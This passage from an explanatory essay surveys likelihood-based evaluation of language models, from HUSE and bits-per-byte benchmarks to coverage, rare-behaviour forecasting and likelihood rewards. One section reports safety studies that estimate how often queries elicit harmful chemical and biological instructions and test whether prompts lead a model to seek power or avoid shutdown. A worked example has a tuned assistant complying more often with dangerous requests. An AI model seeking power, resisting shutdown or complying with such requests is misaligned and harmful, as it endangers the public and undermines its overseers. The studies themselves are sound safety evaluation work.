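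The score also penalises a lack of variety. In the earlier example with two equally common good answers, model A gave them probabilities of 0.45 each and model B gave them 0.90 and 0.09. Model A scores higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.59 for model B, although it gives ten times as many bad answers.

For real text nobody knows p(y), so Hashimoto and colleagues estimate it from human judgement. Twenty crowdworkers rate how "typical" each sentence is, from 1 to 5. On sentences from Reddit, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred. Each sentence then has two coordinates, its average rating and its log-likelihood under the model divided by its length. A simple classifier labels each sentence as human or machine by looking at the 16 sentences nearest to it. Twice the classifier's error rate is the score, which they call *HUSE*. Repeating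 the procedure with the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q, and the rest of the shortfall counts as missing variety:

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

They tested the method on headlines for news stories and replies in casual conversation, at two sampling temperatures:

| | HUSE | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Variety (HUSE-D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
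| Conversation, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Conversation, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

At the lower temperature, human ratings alone could barely distinguish the model's headlines from real ones, but the overall score halved because the likelihoods did distinguish them. The model assigned much higher probability to its own headlines than to the human ones. Today's assistants would probably show the same pattern, since they predict their own text much more confidently than text written by people.

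That matters to someone who wants twenty ideas for a story, but not to someone who needs one good explanation. For the second user, the relevant part of HUSE is HUSE-Q, which doesn't use likelihood. Typicality also differs from approval, since bad advice is typical if it's common. A developer could use experts' answers as the human text, but the raters would then need to know what experts typically write.

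HUSE is also too coarse to detect rare failures. A bad-answer rate of 1 per cent could lower the ideal score by as little as 0.01, but each test used only 100 human and 100 machine sentences, which gives scores near the middle of the scale a standard error of about 0.06. The practical score can also only overestimate the ideal one, so a low HUSE shows that a model differs from the human writers, but a model that differs from them can still score high.

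## Uses for which the likelihood of good answers is suited

Judging a model's own answers works only if the model can write answers worth judging. Developers train many small models to help them decide how to build a large one, and these small models often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

### Models too small to answer

The likelihood of the correct answer can distinguish between models even when none of them solves any of the test problems. Suppose the correct answer to each of 1,000 problems has ten tokens, and one model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.3 while another gives each 0.4. The first model writes the correct answer about 6 times in a million and the second about once in 10,000, so both will probably solve none of the problems. But their losses on the correct answers differ clearly, at 12.0 and 9.2 nats.

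Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much this helps in practice. Their *signal* is the largest gap between any two of a group of comparable models, and their *noise* is how much one model's score varies over the last few saved versions of a training run. They divide both by the average score, so that different measures are comparable. They also took models that an earlier project had trained on 25 different datasets, and checked how often those with 150 million parameters ranked two datasets in the same order as those with a billion. The table compares each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy, with bits per byte on the correct answers:

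| | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same order, usual score | Same order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

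With the usual score, a small model's GSM8K results were no better than chance for choosing between datasets. Bits per byte improved these choices on 90 per cent of the 30 benchmarks. It also made a 13-billion-parameter model's score easier to predict from smaller models on 73 per cent of the benchmarks, but some predictions got much worse. On SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 per cent.

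The paper defines agreement by ranking the small and large models on the same measure, so the last column shows only that small models' likelihoods predict large models' likelihoods, not that they predict which large model will solve more problems.

The Allen Institute for AI, where Heineman and colleagues work, relied on the measure when it built its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes tests that measure bits per byte on correct or human-written answers for models with less than about a billion parameters, and ordinary tests for larger models. To decide how much of each kind of text to use in pretraining, the team trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture. They fitted a formula for each task that predicts bits per byte from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average across tasks.

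To keep easy tokens from dominating the average, the team also used *masked perplexity*, which covers only the hard-to-learn tokens in two collections of chatbot conversations. Bits per byte is also useful for comparing unusual model designs. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare models that split text differently, on 18,523 documents from Olmo 3's validation set.

### Answers that later training has to find

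A base model's likelihoods also affect what developers can get out of it later. Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes writes one. The same is true of *Best-of-N*, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, work out what Best-of-N requires. Let p be the distribution of answers in the training data and q the model's distribution. The *coverage profile* is the share of answers drawn from p that are at least N times less probable under the model:

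Cov_N = P(p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N)

Lower values of the coverage measure are better, despite its name. The paper proves that a low value is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to match a source of good answers with about N attempts. Covering the training data well is not enough if the data contain few good answers.

Average loss is an imperfect guide to coverage. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q), while the coverage profile depends on how often that logarithm is very large. Suppose each problem has one correct answer, which the experts always give. Model A has a loss of 3 nats on every correct answer. Model B has a loss of 0 on nine problems in ten and 20 nats on the tenth:

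| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (nats) | 3 | 2 |
| Correct on a single attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Correct at least once in 100 attempts | 99% | 90% |
| Answers not covered at N = 100 | 0% | 10% |

Model B has the lower average loss and is better for a user who wants one answer. But further attempts hardly help it, because on the hard problems it writes the correct answer about twice in a billion attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, model A writes at least one correct answer to nearly every problem, which reinforcement learning can then reward.

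Chen and colleagues saw the same conflict when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The divergence kept improving, while coverage sometimes got worse. For small N, the two measures were about equally good at predicting how often at least one of N attempts would succeed, but coverage was better for large N.

The divergence can also be large when coverage is good. The paper shows that keeping the shortfall of Best-of-N below ε takes at most about e^(KL/ε) attempts. With a divergence of 2.4 nats and an ε of 0.1, this bound is 26 billion attempts. The divergence of a whole answer usually grows with its length, so the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. In the graph task, the final divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problem, but coverage did not get worse. The divergence can even be infinite. If one writer in 1,000 gives an answer to which the model assigns zero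 probability, the divergence is infinite, although the model fails to cover only 0.1 per cent of the answers.

The paper's main theorem explains why ordinary training often gives good coverage anyway. The model assigns each uncovered answer a log-likelihood at least ln N nats lower than the true distribution does. A model that left many training answers uncovered would therefore have a poor likelihood, so maximum-likelihood training would not select it.

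Nobody can compute the coverage profile directly for human answers, because p is unknown. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares each saved version of a model with every other version and counts the reference answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the version whose highest count against any rival is lowest. With N = 100, the tournament picks model A, because model A never trails model B by more than a factor of 20, while model B trails by at least a factor of 100 on a tenth of the answers. The tournament requires only the loss on each reference answer, which developers already have but usually average over all answers.

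This use works best for short answers with little choice of wording. An extra 20 nats of loss on an expert's essay may mean only that the model would write a different good essay. When a model reasons before it answers, the relevant probability is that of the final answer summed over all its chains of thought, which can be much higher than the probability of one worked solution. The paper doesn't settle exactly what reinforcement learning needs, but its theory fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that held-out loss and success within 64 attempts predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than single-attempt accuracy did.

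### Failures too rare to sample

Likelihood can measure very small probabilities, whether the answer is good or bad. If a model writes a particular dangerous text once in a billion attempts, a developer would have to sample about three billion answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Scoring the text takes one forward pass and gives a loss of 20.7 nats, which corresponds to a probability of one in a billion.

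Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such scores to predict what a model will do over many more queries than its developers can test. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that it leads to a specified behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few queries for which this probability, p, is highest, so the method estimates how high it will get as the number of queries grows. Each query gets the score

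−ln(−ln p)

The method takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fits a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It then extends the line to rarer queries. In terms of loss, a straight line means that the lowest loss on the bad text shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. If that factor is 2, the forecast might look like this:

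| Number of queries | Lowest loss on the bad text (nats) | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4 in a billion billion |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

A developer who sampled an answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would see nothing wrong.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they calculated the probability that each query would elicit one fixed sentence of harmful instructions from two Claude models and their base versions. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell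 curve to all the scores. Seventy-two per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error and this percentage cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. When the method forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The method underestimated it 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

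Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful sentence, the chance that it appears at least once is 99 per cent. The method can also forecast this total risk from 1,000 queries, with an average error of a factor of 20.

The main weakness of scoring a fixed sentence is that it misses paraphrases. The same instructions in a different word order are just as dangerous, so the probability of one sentence gives only a lower limit on the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looking for a keyword. The extrapolation still worked, and in 75 per cent of cases it correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. But sampling answers takes more computation than scoring fixed text.

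Paraphrases are not a problem when the model chooses between two listed actions, because the software can score both. In tests of whether a developer's instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seek power or avoid being shut down, forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 5 percentage points. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts freely. All the forecasts also depend on future queries resembling the tested ones, but attackers change their approach when an attack fails.

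### Likelihood as a reward

Some training methods reward a model for making good answers more probable. *OPERA* does this for reasoning about open-ended writing tasks. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the software measures how probable an expert's answer is after each attempt. Part of an attempt's reward is the share of the other attempts it beats on this measure. A second part, weighted more heavily, counts the steps where the model reconsidered, using a word such as "wait", and the expert's answer became more probable.

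Ranking attempts this way avoids many of the problems with comparing models. The same model scores the same expert's text every time, so the text's length and style don't vary, and only what the model wrote beforehand can change the result.

In the paper's check against GPT-4o, with eight attempts at each of 50 prompts, the rankings by likelihood and by GPT-4o had an average Kendall's tau of 0.54 and a Spearman correlation of 0.58. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.54 means that the two rankings agreed on 77 per cent of pairs. That is good enough for a training signal, which averages over many attempts, but not for deciding whether a single answer is acceptable. The check also scored the expert's answer given only the model's reasoning. In training, the model's own finished answer comes before the expert's too, so an attempt might score higher just by sharing phrases with the expert's answer.

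The trained model's own writing is better evidence. On WritingBench, where a model judges the writing, Qwen3-8B scored 76.6 before reinforcement learning and 78.2 after OPERA. A version trained instead on a judge's scores got 76.4. OPERA also scored highest on three other writing tests, but those results were noisier.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, build a preference-tuning method directly on perplexity. For each pair, the loss is

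loss = −1 / perplexity(chosen) + 1 / perplexity(rejected)

If the chosen answer has a perplexity of 2 and the rejected one 4, the loss is −0.5 + 0.25, or −0.25. Unlike DPO, the method has no penalty strength to tune and does not need a copy of the starting model. The pressure against a rejected answer is proportional to its inverse perplexity, so it fades as the answer becomes improbable. For one-token answers, inverse perplexity is the raw probability, so the loss resembles the naive linear score. The loss encourages the model to concentrate probability on the best answer instead of matching the annotators' distribution.

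Xiao and colleagues report that their method, which optimises perplexity, scored up to 5.7 points higher than earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2. When they used it to train Mistral 7B, the likelihood of the preferred answers still fell, though by less than with SimPO. So a method can do well in judged tests even when it makes the preferred answers less likely.

Likelihood did worse as a reward in Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), *GFLOWPO*, which is about finding good instructions for a model whose parameters stay fixed. The researchers first planned to reward instructions that made the correct answers to a few training examples more likely. They tested this idea by sampling 1,000 instructions for six text classification tasks. For most tasks, the likelihood of the training answers was only weakly correlated with accuracy on test examples. The number of training examples the model answered correctly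 predicted test accuracy better on all six tasks, so they used that number as the reward.

This seems to contradict the results for small models, but here the model already classified 65 per cent of the examples correctly with a hand-written instruction, so counting correct answers was informative. Counting reveals little when a model gets almost everything wrong, and it isn't possible for OPERA's writing tasks, which have no single correct answer.

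### Why a target makes a poor test

Merely selecting models by a score makes the score weaker evidence of quality. Suppose likelihood and quality are normally distributed across many versions of a model, with a correlation of 0.6. A version whose likelihood is three standard deviations above average has an expected quality only 1.8 standard deviations above average. The rest of its lead comes from style, luck and other things that raise likelihood but not quality.

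Training on the score can do more damage, because it can produce kinds of model that were not in the original sample. The driving model that ranked the best response first 99.5 per cent of the time, but wrote mostly "textt", is an extreme example. Nobody could have predicted that failure from a correlation measured on ordinary models.

Fresh reference answers only partly solve this problem. They show whether a model has memorised the training answers, but a model that has learned to score well without writing well may do the same on new text. After training a model on likelihood, developers need a different kind of measure, such as the judged writing tests in OPERA.

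Developers also need tests that played no part in their decisions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues that they should routinely set some evaluation tasks aside and declare which ones. The Olmo 3 team held back four benchmarks until after release. The 32-billion-parameter model beat its predecessor on all four, which gives some reassurance about a process that relied on bits per byte. But so much else had changed between the two models that we can't tell from this result how much the likelihood-based choice of data contributed.

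### Reporting a comparison of two models

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to replace its assistant with a version that has had more preference tuning. Before testing either model, the developers fix the prompts and collect good answers from pharmacists and from an unrelated language model. They also collect medicine leaflets as control text, since leaflets cover the same subject but aren't answers to anyone's question. For the margins, the same author writes a good and a bad answer of similar length to each prompt. Finally, each model writes one answer per prompt with the settings that customers get, and people check the answers that a judge flags, along with a sample of the rest. The results might be:

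| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte, pharmacists' answers | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Bits per byte, other model's answers | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Bits per byte, leaflets | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Pairs ranked correctly, all topics | 71% | 72% |
| Margin of refusing over complying, dangerous requests (nats) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Bad answers to 1,200 ordinary questions | 24 | 10 |
| Bad answers to 300 dangerous requests | 3 | 12 |

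The new model assigns a lower likelihood to the preferred answers, but its likelihood for the leaflets has fallen by the same amount. It is now worse at predicting text about medicines in general, though its answers to ordinary questions are better. This decline in prediction is common after preference tuning and is not a reason to reject the model.

The new model does worse on dangerous requests. Its margin on them has fallen and it complied with them four times as often, but the overall share of correctly ranked pairs doesn't show this. Both differences in the sampled answers are a little over two standard errors, so the developers should sample more answers before relying on the exact rates. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous request, the rate of dangerous answers rises from about one to four per million conversations. Whether fewer ordinary mistakes are worth that increase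 depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which none of these figures measures.

Other patterns permit other conclusions:

| Pattern | What the developers can conclude |
|---|---|
| Loss falls on one author's answers only | The model has probably moved towards that author's style |
| Loss rises on preferred answers but not on control text, and sampled answers are as good as before | The model probably now prefers other good answers |
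| Margins rise but the sampled bad-answer rate does not change | The model ranks these pairs better, with no sign of better behaviour |
| A margin falls on one topic, but the sample contains no bad answers | The topic needs a larger sample |
| Loss falls for every author but not on control text, and the bad-answer rate falls | The model has probably improved on this kind of question |
| Loss on preferred answers rises by several nats per token | Something may be badly wrong, and someone should read the output at once |

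The developers should also state whether they used any of these likelihoods to train or select the new model. If they did, only the sampled answers can show that it behaves better. For a base model that can't yet answer questions, they may have only the likelihood rows. Those rows can help them choose the model's training data, but not decide whether to release it.
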